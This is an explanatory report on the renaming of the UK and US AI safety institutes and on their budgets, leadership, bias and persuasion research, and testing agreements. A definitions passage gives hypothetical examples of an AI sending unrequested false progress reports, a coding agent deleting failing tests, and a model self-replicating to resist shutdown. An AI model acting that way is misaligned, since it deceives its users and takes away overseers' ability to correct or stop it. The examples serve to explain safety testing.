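# What survived when governments turned AI safety institutes into security and standards bodies

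## What were the AI safety institutes, and how were they renamed?

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI systems for dangerous abilities and researches how to make them safer. Britain and the United States each announced one in November 2023. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The United States renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and then the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026. It is hard to say how much of their safety work ended when the names changed.

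### Why governments wanted their own testers

The AI Safety Summit, which the British government hosted at Bletchley Park in early November 2023, was the occasion for founding both institutes. ChatGPT was then a year old. Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, called its release a "Sputnik moment for humanity" and gave the new British institute the mission of minimising surprise from further advances.

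In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK government gave several reasons why a state should do this testing itself. Most evaluations of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of the day) took place inside the companies that built them, which followed no common standard, and nobody outside could verify the results. Some tests also require knowledge that governments keep secret. For example, to judge whether a model's advice on making a chemical weapon would work, a tester has to know what works. Finally, ministers needed to understand the technology better than they did in 2023 to regulate it well.

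The UK institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a government team that was already working on AI risk. According to *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* (Markson, 2023), the institute took over the taskforce's safety research and evaluations. The taskforce's other jobs, finding uses for AI in public services and building Britain's own AI capabilities, stayed with policy officials in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which also housed the institute.

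The US AI Safety Institute appeared at the same time as its British counterpart. The Commerce Department housed it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement science and technical standards. In the UK government's press release from the summit's last day, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo promised that the two institutes would work "in lockstep". As the AI Seoul Summit opened in 2024, Raimondo announced a strategic vision and a plan for an international network of such institutes in NIST's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*.

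Neither body is a regulator. The UK government said so in the institute's founding paper, adding that the institute would not be responsible for release decisions or certify any system as "safe". The US arrangement has also been voluntary under both President Biden and President Trump. Leading companies agreed under Biden to share details of their models with the new institute. ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes Trump's Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, as saying of AI models in May 2025 that "we're not going to regulate it".

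*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, draws a contrast with car safety. The US road safety agency crashes cars with dummies inside, publishes the data and then prescribes national standards. An AI institute can run similar tests if the developer gives it access to the model, but it cannot prescribe standards. A developer that dislikes the result may still release the model unless another law or agency prevents it.

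### What the testers look for

An **evaluation** is a structured test of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or how well its safeguards hold. A tester might give a model a hundred programs with known security flaws and count how many it breaks into. A break-in shows that the model has the ability, but a failure doesn't show that it lacks the ability, because the tester may have prompted it badly or given it poor tools. The UK government's founding paper for its institute listed evaluators' underestimation of models as a research topic, and this problem is one reason the institute declined to call any system safe.

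**Safeguards** are the training and filters meant to make a model refuse or block harmful requests, such as a request for instructions on making a nerve agent. According to the institute's 2023 founding paper, existing safeguards could not stop a determined attacker. The institute therefore planned to attack them itself, by hand or with automated tools, targeting either a whole system or one component at a time.

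Testers also distinguish a model's **capability**, what it can do when asked, from its **propensity**, what it tends to do unasked. A model that writes a convincing false progress report on request has shown a capability for deception, while one that sends its operator a false report nobody requested has shown a propensity for it. A tester can measure a capability by asking for the behavior and scoring the answer. Measuring a propensity takes more setup, because the tester has to build a situation in which the model could misbehave, give it no instruction to do so, and watch. The UK institute's founding paper covered both under the phrase "abilities and tendencies".

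Three more terms describe how harm might come about.

- **Misuse** is harm done by people who use a model for a bad purpose: a fraudster has a chatbot write thousands of personal scam messages.
- **Misalignment** means that a model pursues aims or takes actions its developers and users did not intend: a coding agent, told to make every software test pass, deletes the tests that fail.
- **Loss of control** is a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system: a model copies itself to outside computers and keeps running after its operators try to shut it down.

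Misalignment does not always lead to loss of control. The agent that deleted the tests is misaligned in a small way, and its user can restore the files. The worry is about more capable systems that resist correction, which is why the founding paper listed deceiving human operators, self-replication and adapting to attempts to intervene as abilities to watch for. It also suggested tracking whether AI could help build more powerful AI, since that might bring rapid advances.

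Misuse and misalignment need different tests, which matters for the renamings because "security" most readily suggests defence against hostile people. Peter Kyle, the British minister who introduced the word, used it more broadly. Ten days after the announcement, he wrote to the chair of the House of Commons science committee that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious users (Kyle, 2025).

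### The changes of name

| Date | Country | Change |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Both | Britain launches the AI Safety Institute; the US names its own AI Safety Institute |
| 14 February 2025 | UK | AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute |
| 3 June 2025 | US | US AI Safety Institute becomes Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) |
| 22 July 2026 | UK | No new name, but the government announces the institute's move to the Cabinet Office |
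| Between 29 September and 8 November 2026 | US | CAISI becomes Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) |

Kyle announced the British change at the Munich Security Conference, days after an international AI summit in Paris. The UK government said in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that the new name reflected the institute's focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute also gained a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office, the interior ministry. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said that its focus had been on security "from the start".

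The United States explained its June 2025 change more sharply. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations" had been used "under the guise of national security", and promised that the new center would free innovators from such limits while keeping commercial AI secure. A week later, NIST's acting director, Burkhardt (2025), confirmed in *NIST Announcements* that the center remained part of the agency.

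Five days before Lutnick's statement, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported the planned name and an early draft of the press release, which gave the body largely the same responsibilities as before. Before the statement came out, the administration replaced "safety and leadership" with "standards and innovation."

The most recent American name has less to do with the center itself than with a government-wide change in terminology. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an order telling federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, the White House said the old term implies that the tools merely copy human thinking. Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*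 reports that the order covers the executive branch "to the maximum extent permitted by law". The order applies the existing statutory definition of AI to the new term, and it gave the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to propose an updated definition to Congress.

By the following afternoon, NIST had changed the title of its general topic page on AI, first posted in 2017, to *Super intelligence*. The center's name change is harder to date, but it had happened by 8 November, when ABC News used the new name and described the old one as current "until recently".

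Britain moved its institute without renaming it. In July 2026 the prime minister broke up the science department and redistributed its functions. Under the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), the institute went to the Cabinet Office, the central department that supports the prime minister, along with responsibility for AI strategy and for the use of AI in the public sector. By mid-November the AI Security Institute described itself on the government's website as part of the Cabinet Office, though in October the page description on its separate research website still placed it in the science department.

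### Label, mandate and work

A renaming can change a body's label, its mandate (the tasks the government assigns it) or its work (what its staff actually test, study and publish). Any of these can change without the others, and the short history of these two bodies already has examples.

In autumn 2026 the United States changed little about its center except the name. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page lists the same six tasks that Lutnick assigned in June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". The only other edits update the center's initials and replace references to NIST's Information Technology Laboratory with the vaguer "NIST staff".

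The June 2025 renaming was different because it also changed the mandate. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) described the old institute as an office for understanding and defining the risks of AI and offering guidance on how to reduce them. Lutnick's list of tasks for the center still includes testing, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also includes comparing American systems with those of adversaries, looking for backdoors in foreign models, and representing the country abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of its technology, a task closer to trade diplomacy than to safety testing.

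The British case is less clear. Kyle said in February 2025 that the institute's work "won't change", and the same press release ruled out a focus on bias or freedom of speech. Yet the founding paper of 2023 had listed biased outputs, discrimination and effects on democracy among the subjects of the institute's early evaluations. Both 2025 statements can be true if the institute had never done much on those subjects, or if by "work" Kyle meant only the security testing. Otherwise, the work did change. The wording of the announcement isn't enough to tell, so the answer has to come from what the staff did before and after it.

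The center's work can also change while its name and assigned tasks stay the same. ABC News reported that in August 2026 members of Congress began asking why the US center had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on how safely certain AI systems performed. The center still had its June 2025 name and mandate at the time. Some of its work has continued through the latest renaming, though. In early December 2026, NIST's news list included an April CAISI evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download). It also included a new CAISSI draft on how to measure uplift, meaning how much better people do a task with a model than with other tools. The center is accepting public comments on the draft until 22 February 2027.

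## How much staff, leadership and money did the institutes lose or keep?

The US center has lost three directors since February 2025 and still had no permanent one in November 2026. But most of the firings that reporters expected to shut it down in early 2025 did not happen, and its budget has stayed at about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the UK institute's.

### The firings of early 2025

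Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, left on 5 February 2025, after a year in the job and four months before the government renamed the institute. Insurance Journal (2025) credited Kelly with overseeing the agreements under which OpenAI and Anthropic let the institute test their models before release. President Trump had already revoked President Biden's 2023 order on AI, and his administration's plans for the institute were unclear. The institute's staff did not go to the AI summit in Paris the week after Kelly left.

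On 19 February, two weeks after Kelly left, Bloomberg Government's *Trump Team Plans Mass Firings at Key Agency for AI and Chips* (2025) reported that NIST, the institute's parent agency, was preparing to fire up to about 500 probationary employees. Probationary employees are new to a federal job and easier to dismiss than established staff. The institute had many of them because it was barely a year old. Some employees received verbal notice that day, although officials had not yet decided how many people to fire.

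Axios' *Scoop* put the planned cuts at 497 people, about one in seven of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees. They included 74 postdoctoral researchers and more than half the staff of CHIPS for America, NIST's program to support semiconductor manufacturing and research. Axios wrote that the cuts left the AI institute "gutted", and Fortune (2025) called it "effectively done for".

On 3 March the Commerce Department dismissed 73 probationary employees at NIST, about a seventh of the number planned and 2 percent of the agency's staff. According to Axios (2025), 42 of them worked in the CHIPS offices and none were technical staff. If that is right, nobody who tests models lost their job in this round. The other 31 may have included some of the institute's administrative or policy staff, but no report gave a count for the institute.

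Nextgov's *NIST fires over 70 probationary employees* (2025) reported that NIST had hired the 42 under provisions of the CHIPS and Science Act, which fits poorly with the claim about technical staff. The 2022 law let the agency recruit scientists, engineers and other specialists in critical technologies. People hired this way did not necessarily work in a CHIPS office, and in principle they could include AI specialists. Axios' version still seems more likely, because one dismissed employee said that two-thirds of the CHIPS for America staff had lost their jobs that day.

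It was also uncertain whether the dismissals were legal. A federal court in California had recently ruled that the government's personnel office had no authority to order other agencies to fire people. The National Science Foundation had begun taking back the staff it had dismissed, while the Commerce Department went ahead with its own dismissals.

ABC News reported in November 2026 that people had left the center, but didn't say how many. The best later evidence is NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*, which lists posts by program. Posts in NIST's main research account fell from 2,675 in fiscal 2025 to 2,450 in fiscal 2026, which ran from October 2025 through September 2026. AI posts rose from 81 to 93, while every other program, including quantum science, biotechnology and advanced manufacturing, lost between about 8 and 12 percent of its posts.

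Those 93 posts cover all of NIST's AI work, of which the center is only a part, and some may be vacant, so the figure doesn't show how many testers left or stayed. It still makes it hard to argue that NIST was cutting back its AI work, because AI was the only area that grew while the others shrank.

### Three directors and an acting one

For the fourteen months after Kelly's departure, the clearest authority over the center was the head of its parent agency, NIST. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Craig Burkhardt* page, Burkhardt returned to NIST in January 2025 as deputy director and also served as acting director until a permanent one took office. News reports on the later appointments name no director of the center itself between Kelly and April 2026. The official publicly answering for the center when it was renamed and given a new list of tasks in June 2025 was therefore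 also running all of NIST.

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and, from December 2024, at Anthropic. Burns was gone within the week, and there are two accounts of how that happened.

Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026), citing the Washington Post, reports that Burns started work on a Monday and the White House pushed him out that Thursday. The Post's anonymous sources said officials were concerned about his time at Anthropic. MeriTalk, also citing the Post, wrote that the White House acted after it realized he had worked there. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year as Trump's China AI fight* also attributed his removal to his ties to the company.

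The Commerce Department gave a milder account. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* that Burns was still onboarding when the department picked someone else. A department official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said only that the department had decided to move in a different direction. The article at first said Burns would leave the center, but a correction withdrew that wording.

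The two versions are partly compatible, since a person in the first four days of a federal job may well still be onboarding. They disagree about who made the decision and why. The reported motive comes from unnamed sources, but it is plausible because Anthropic had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared the company a supply-chain risk. If a past job at Anthropic does disqualify a candidate, the center has a recruiting problem that money won't fix, because many of the people who know how to test the most capable models learned at the companies that build them.

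Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in the first Trump administration and then spent nearly four years as a vice president at MITRE, a nonprofit technology research organization. By 20 July 2026 Fall had resigned too, after three months. Axios quoted a Commerce official as saying that the department had always intended the appointment to be temporary, but the department's April announcement called Fall the center's "next Director" and didn't mention a time limit.

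Arvind Raman then became acting director. Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, had become director of NIST three weeks earlier, on 30 June, and kept that job. The Commerce Department told Axios that it expected to announce a new director "in the coming weeks". Sixteen weeks later, on 8 November, ABC News reported that the center still had no permanent leader and that its officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

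The vacancy came at a bad time. Johnson notes in *Director of Commerce AI standards office out after three months* that the White House had by then made the center's work one of its main ways of deciding which new models represent a step change in hacking or other abilities. The center had a known full-time director for about three of the 22 months between Kelly's departure and early December 2026.

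### What Congress gave and what the President asked for

The center has no budget line of its own in the appropriations law. Congress funds NIST and explains in an accompanying statement how it wants the agency to spend the money. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations* quotes the fiscal 2026 statement as directing at least $55 million to NIST's AI research and "up to" $10 million to work through the center. NIST could therefore have spent less than $10 million on the center and still followed the statement, but it seems not to have done so, since its budget documents put the center's existing base at $11 million.

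| Fiscal year | All NIST work on AI | The US center's part |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, appropriation | $51.0 million | No separate line |
| 2026, appropriation | $56.0 million | Up to $10 million (Congress); $11 million (NIST) |
| 2027, President's request | $73.0 million | $27 million |
| 2027, House committee | No separate line | Up to $15 million |

In fiscal 2025, the year of the firings and the renaming, NIST obligated, or committed to spend, $38.2 million of its $51 million AI appropriation. That was 75 percent, compared with 98 percent for its research account as a whole, so money was not the only limit on NIST's AI work that year. Slow hiring or delayed contracts could explain the gap. NIST planned to catch up by obligating $70 million for AI in fiscal 2026, more than that year's appropriation. These figures cover all of NIST's AI work, so the center's share of the delay is unknown.

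The fiscal 2027 budget request is the best evidence that the Trump administration wanted to keep the center. Excluding one-off projects that members of Congress had added, the President proposed to cut NIST by 28 percent, from $1,184 million to $854 million. Quantum science would lose 32 percent and biotechnology 35 percent. The request's only program increase was $16 million for the center, which would raise its funding from $11 million to $27 million. *NIST Budget Update*, a slide deck by two NIST officials (Gates and Szakal, 2026), lists the new total as $28 million, probably because it includes an inflation adjustment that the formal request counts separately.

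Of the new money, $11 million would pay for rapid testing of American and foreign systems. The other $5 million would go to research and publishing evaluations, under the heading of AI that protects "free speech and American values". In its justification, NIST lists cybersecurity, chemical and biological threats, and Chinese models as subjects. NIST describes the work in terms of commercial competition, with the stated goal of American "marketplace dominance", but most of it is recognizably what the old institute did.

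The House Appropriations Committee (2026) offered less, up to $15 million, and wanted the center's money to also cover a new grant program on the security of AI chips and ways of verifying their location. That would leave less than $15 million for testing. The committee approved the bill by 32 votes to 28 on 13 May (House Appropriations Committee, *Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act*, 2026). In mid-June, Gates and Szakal still listed the House and Senate versions as work in progress.

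Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that a separate bill would authorize $20 million a year for the center, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money. In November 2026, more than a month into the new fiscal year, ABC News reported that the center's funding was still $10 million. By then OpenAI, one of the companies whose models the center tests, had asked policymakers to give the center more money.

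### The gap with Britain

ABC News put the US center's $10 million at about one-eighth of the UK institute's annual budget, which implies a UK budget of about $80 million. That is £62 million at an assumed rate of $1.30 to the pound, or £59 million at $1.35. Because "about one-eighth" is rounded, the true figure could easily be a few million higher or lower.

NIST's base of $11 million gives the center a little under a seventh of the British budget. The House committee's $15 million would raise that to just under a fifth. The President's $27 million, the largest proposal for 2027, would raise it to about a third, even though Britain's AI industry is far smaller than America's.

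We can't tell from a single ratio from late 2026 whether the UK institute gained or lost money when Britain renamed it. The British change did look different from the American one in staffing and leadership. The UK institute kept its chair and gained its criminal misuse team in the same month that NIST staff were waiting to hear who would lose their jobs.

### What a small team can do with $10 million

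NIST's request gives a rough idea of what testing costs the US government. The extra $16 million would fund 34 new posts, or about $470,000 per post in the first year. Less than a third of the money would go on salaries. The technical posts pay about $144,000 to $169,000, and NIST expected hiring to take time, so it budgeted for only 25 full-time workers' pay in 2027. Much of the remaining money would go on research contracts ($3.0 million), outside services ($2.1 million) and equipment ($1.8 million).

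At the same cost per post, the existing $11 million would support about 23 people, though the center's actual costs may differ. This rough estimate helps explain the output NIST has promised. NIST told Congress that with current funding the center would publish four reports on frontier models in 2027, four in 2028 and five a year from 2029. With the increase, it would publish eight, then ten, then twelve. Four a year is few when several companies each release more than one major model in that time, although the center also tests models without publishing the results.

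A team of this size can do useful work if it limits itself to a few tasks. Once someone has written an automated test, running it on another model is fairly cheap, and the developer usually supplies access to the model. A couple of good specialists can find weaknesses in a company's safeguards that its own staff missed, and can check whether a developer's published results hold up.

The cost rises quickly when testers want to be confident that a model cannot do something. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hacking test has 100 tasks, that testers allow ten attempts per task, and that each attempt uses $100 of computing. Running the test once costs 100 × 10 × $100 = $100,000. To guard against underestimating the model, the testers run it with three different sets of tools and instructions, which raises the cost to $300,000. Doing this for four models a year costs $1.2 million, more than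 a tenth of the center's budget. That covers only one kind of risk and excludes pay for the people who design the test and read the results.

Experiments with human participants are harder still for a small team. To learn whether a model helps novices with laboratory work, for example, testers have to recruit people, split them into groups with and without the model, and supervise them. A small team can occasionally pay a contractor to run such a study, but it can't repeat the study for every new model.

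A small team can also lose much of its expertise when one person leaves. NIST's request lists new posts for two senior specialists in offensive hacking and two physical scientists. If one of either pair left for a company that pays more, half of that expertise would go too, though total headcount would barely change. This is one reason to be careful with the reassuring figures on posts at NIST, since a center could keep every post and still lose the ability to run a particular test.

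Budget and headcount figures can understate the center's capacity because they may leave out borrowed staff. US agencies can lend employees to one another for months at a time, an arrangement known as a detail. The lending agency may keep paying the salary or ask for reimbursement. If an intelligence agency lends the center a hacking expert and keeps paying the salary, the center can do more testing, but the expert appears in neither its spending nor its posts. The center loses that extra capacity when the lender recalls the expert. If the center lends one of its own testers to another office, the tester stays in its headcount while doing that office's work.

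The same problem exists inside NIST. Congress described the $10 million as a way to expand NIST's AI efforts *through* the center, and the center's assigned tasks include working with other NIST staff. Some of the remaining $45 million that NIST received for AI in fiscal 2026 may therefore support the center's testing without counting toward its budget. The $10 million is a fair measure of the money the center controls, but only a rough guide to how much testing it can do.

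## What happened to government work on bias, fairness and misinformation?

In early 2025 both governments stopped asking for work on bias, meaning AI systems treating some groups of people worse than others. More of the research related to misinformation continued, mainly because the UK institute kept studying how AI persuades people.

### The work before 2025

In the institute's founding paper, the UK government made "societal impacts" one of four priorities for early evaluations. The category included biased outputs and discrimination, along with privacy, manipulation and trust in institutions. The government also suggested that the institute might develop ways to search training data for bias. These plans relied on work by other organizations, including the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body. In September 2024 the UK institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, published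 a study of whether people want AI to be more human-like, which concerns manipulation rather than discrimination. Britain may therefore have given up planned work on bias more than an existing program.

The American record was longer, but most of it belonged to NIST as a whole. According to Bloomberg Government's *Government AI Hub With Bipartisan Backers Braces for Trump*, the agency had worked on bias in facial recognition for decades, since before the technology reached police forces and smartphones. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), a voluntary guide for organizations that build or use AI, also lists fairness, "with harmful biases managed", among the characteristics of a trustworthy system, alongside safety and security.

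The US AI Safety Institute contributed mostly by steering other people's research. It ran a consortium of outside partners, which had more than 290 member organizations by March 2026, according to NIST's slide deck *Artificial Intelligence Update*. Members sign a cooperative research and development agreement, a contract under which a federal laboratory and outside researchers work together. The version in use before March 2025 encouraged them to find and fix biases related to gender, race, age or wealth inequality, according to B&T's *Trump wants America First AI in a bid to remove AI safety*. The agreement is good evidence of what the institute wanted from its partners, but not of how much fairness research they did.

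### What each government cut

The UK government ruled out a focus on bias when it renamed the institute, and the research agenda that followed did not list bias or discrimination as a risk area. The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, which the trade association techUK (2025) dates to May 2025, names six risk areas: cyber misuse, dual-use science, criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience and human influence.

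The last two areas keep much of the work from the old "societal impacts" heading. Human influence covers manipulation, deception and emotional attachment to chatbots. Societal resilience, new in 2025, covers overreliance on AI, disruption of the labor market and the mass spread of AI-generated content. The institute therefore continued and expanded its study of AI's effects on society, but no longer examined who gets treated unfairly.

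In the United States, the first cut came in early March 2025, when NIST sent consortium members a revised agreement. WIRED first reported the change in an article that EMEA Tribune reprinted as *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*. NIST deleted "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members. It also deleted the development of tools to authenticate content, track its origin and label synthetic material. NIST replaced these with a request to prioritize "reducing ideological bias".

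Some later reports made the change sound more sweeping. B&T wrote that NIST had told scientists to avoid considering these subjects, and Biometric Update's *As Trump's AI deregulation, job cuts sink in, industry gets spooked* described an order to remove them from the scientists' objectives. The government had taken words out of a list of expected skills without banning the work. A university in the consortium could presumably go on testing models for fairness, although the government no longer asked it to.

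The agreement kept the word "bias" but with a different meaning. A hiring model shows group bias if it scores equally qualified applicants differently by sex or race. Ideological bias usually means that a model's answers lean toward one political view. Researchers measure the two differently, and a model can have either one without the other.

The second American cut is unfinished. In its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, "Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion" and climate change from its *AI Risk Management Framework*. In March 2026 NIST listed the revised framework among its future products. Its website still carries the 2023 text, with a notice that a revision is in progress. That text includes a warning that AI without proper controls can worsen inequitable outcomes. In April 2026 NIST also announced on the framework's web page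 that it was planning a companion guide for operators of critical infrastructure.

The delay may be procedural, since NIST wrote the original after a formal request for information, three workshops and two public drafts, and repeating even part of that takes time. It is also unclear how much the revision will remove. The instruction doesn't name fairness or harmful bias, so NIST could delete the passages on equity and keep the advice to check whether a system works equally well for different people. It could also read the instruction broadly and remove both.

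Some American work on false content survived as forensic science. NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, which is separate from the US center, is developing a benchmark for tools that detect deepfakes, meant to be reliable enough for use in court. It planned to release a first set of data and tools in September 2026. The Action Plan that struck misinformation from the framework also recommended that NIST consider expanding this project. The laboratory also continued a program that evaluates generated text, images, video and deepfakes, and another on the positive and negative impacts of AI systems in use. The US center was instructed to check Chinese models for Communist Party talking points and censorship.

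### Persuasion research in Britain

The UK institute's founding paper lists persuasion twice, once among societal impacts and once, next to disinformation campaigns, among the abilities that malicious people might exploit. It lists bias only among societal impacts, so an institute that concentrated on security had an obvious reason to keep working on persuasion but not on bias.

The UK institute's researchers have studied persuasion at a scale that few university groups could afford. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Oxford researchers reveal how conversational AI can change political opinions* (2025) describes a joint study, published in *Science*, with nearly 77,000 British participants. Kobi Hackenburg, the study's lead author and a research scientist at the UK institute, then led a second project, which the UK institute funded, on whether AI could outperform skilled human persuaders.

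*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments run between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations involving 6,923 people. The researchers first posted the results in June 2026 and revised them in November. In the first three experiments, each participant rated a position on a British policy issue from 0 to 100, chatted by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The software randomly assigned participants to an AI arguing for the position, a human arguing for it, or an AI chatting about something unrelated. Nobody told them whether they were talking to a person.

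The human persuaders included winners of a four-round online persuasion tournament and debaters from world championships, who had time to research the issues and could win £1,000 bonuses. In the first two experiments, AI moved people 13.9 points further toward the assigned position than the unrelated chat did. Among participants who began as opponents, 48 percent became supporters after talking to AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent across the groups of human persuaders.

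A coaching tool let the debaters practice against the AI and see what it would have written at key moments. They improved but still lost to the AI. The researchers then slowed the AI down and shortened its messages to match the debaters, which reduced its performance to the coached group's level.

| Persuader | Average message | Average delay | Points behind unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted AI | 294 words | Under 1 second | – |
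| Elite debaters | 54 words | 95 seconds | 6.0 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 59 words | 110 seconds | 4.1 |
| AI held to human speed and length | 55 words | 92 seconds | 4.2 |

The third experiment used 19 professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. They finished 5.9 points behind AI. In the fourth, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking either to AI or to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7 pence.

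The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, compared with about 12 when the researchers slowed it down, and the number of claims correlated closely with how far participants' views shifted. False claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as true ones. Participants were also bad at noticing false claims, and their sense that their partner had lied had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were false. If that holds outside the experiment, readers won't provide much of a check on a persuasive system that gets its facts wrong, and its accuracy will depend on the people who build and deploy it.

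The effects had mostly faded when the team surveyed 2,782 people from the first three experiments again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations had disappeared. The participants were also paid volunteers talking to strangers, with only a £1 bonus at stake. The study is strong evidence that AI is more persuasive than skilled humans in a single text conversation, but much weaker evidence that it can shift an electorate.

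The institute treats this research as sensitive. Its policy prevented the team from releasing more than 24 example transcripts, partly because they contain personal data and partly because someone could use transcripts labeled with their results to train a more persuasive model.

Other work on how AI influences people also continued. The institute published a study in September 2025 on whether chatbots inform or misinform voters, and one in April 2026 on making models less sycophantic, or less inclined to tell users what they want to hear. In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk on the team's studies, Gausen reported that people sought more AI companionship over time while enjoying it less. None of this replaces testing for discrimination. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was significantly more persuasive than humans in 45 of 49 subgroups, but that comparison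 measures persuasion rather than unfair treatment.

### Is a discriminatory system an unsafe one?

Critics of the British change said the government was abandoning work on existing harms. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, one of the bodies whose work the founding paper had promised to build on, was "deeply concerned", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. A critic quoted in UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* cited the International AI Safety Report, an expert review that came out of the Bletchley summit, as evidence that AI can amplify social biases and cause discriminatory outcomes. In the US, Tech Policy Press' *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable Tech Innovators* argued that years of research on well-documented harms were being discarded. It traced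 the trend to the consortium, where a working group on society and technology had become one on safety and security.

These complaints rest on the claim that discriminatory failures are safety failures. Suppose a model that reads medical scans misses twice as many tumors in one group of patients as in another. The malfunction harms patients in the first group, and a test that reports only average accuracy could miss it. The claim also fits how the UK government used the word "safety" in 2023, when it counted biased outputs and systemic discrimination among the "safety-relevant properties" that its institute would assess.

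The best reply is that all of this is true, but a center with $10 million a year has to leave something out, and others may be better placed to do this testing. The UK institute says it picks risks that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, and solutions that a government research body is best placed to deliver. Many bias tests don't need the secret knowledge that weapons tests do. A university team can send a public model 1,000 job applications twice, change only the names, and compare the scores. Discrimination also tends to happen in a particular use, such as hiring or lending, where regulators, unlike AI institutes, can order a company to stop.

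That is a good argument for the British decision, but it fits the American one poorly. The consortium's members did much of their own research, so asking them to consider fairness used few of the institute's resources, and deleting the request freed few for other work. In the same revision, NIST also added a new subject, ideological bias, which it would not have done if it were simply specializing.

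The reply also depends on somebody else doing the work. The UK government named no other body to take over bias when it announced the change, and the critic in UKAuthority said it was unclear whether any plan remained. Equality law still applies to British employers and lenders that use AI, but enforcing it against a particular company is different from testing the models that thousands of companies share.

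American regulators moved in the same direction as NIST. According to AI Governance Handbook's *US Federal*, federal laws against discrimination in employment and credit still apply to AI systems. But in January 2025 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and the office that polices discrimination by federal contractors withdrew their guidance on AI. Sector regulators still examine how companies use the technology. The OCC (2026), which supervises national banks, has given its examiners a framework for reviewing banks' use of AI, including in credit decisions, but this doesn't replace public tests of general-purpose models. A job applicant who suspects that a model marked them down can still sue, but without those agencies' AI guidance to support the case, and probably without any government test of the model to offer as evidence.

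## How do the pre-deployment testing agreements work, and did they survive?

The US center's agreements with AI companies survived the 2025 renaming, and the number of companies has since grown from two to five. The agreements cover pre-deployment testing, which means evaluating a model before its developer releases it, but they don't let the center stop a release. The government has not published their text, so the public knows the terms only in outline, from announcements and the companies' accounts of the joint work.

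### From two companies to five

On 29 August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute announced memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would receive each company's major new models before and after their public release. It would also work with each company to research how to evaluate models and reduce their risks, and it planned to suggest safety improvements together with its British counterpart. The memoranda recorded what the parties intended to do, and Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, described them as not legally binding.

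NIST tied the agreements to President Biden's 2023 order on AI, but they did not lapse when President Trump revoked it. In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each described work with the center that had gone on for a year or more, including during the firings and the June renaming (OpenAI, *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI*, 2025; Anthropic, *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, 2025).

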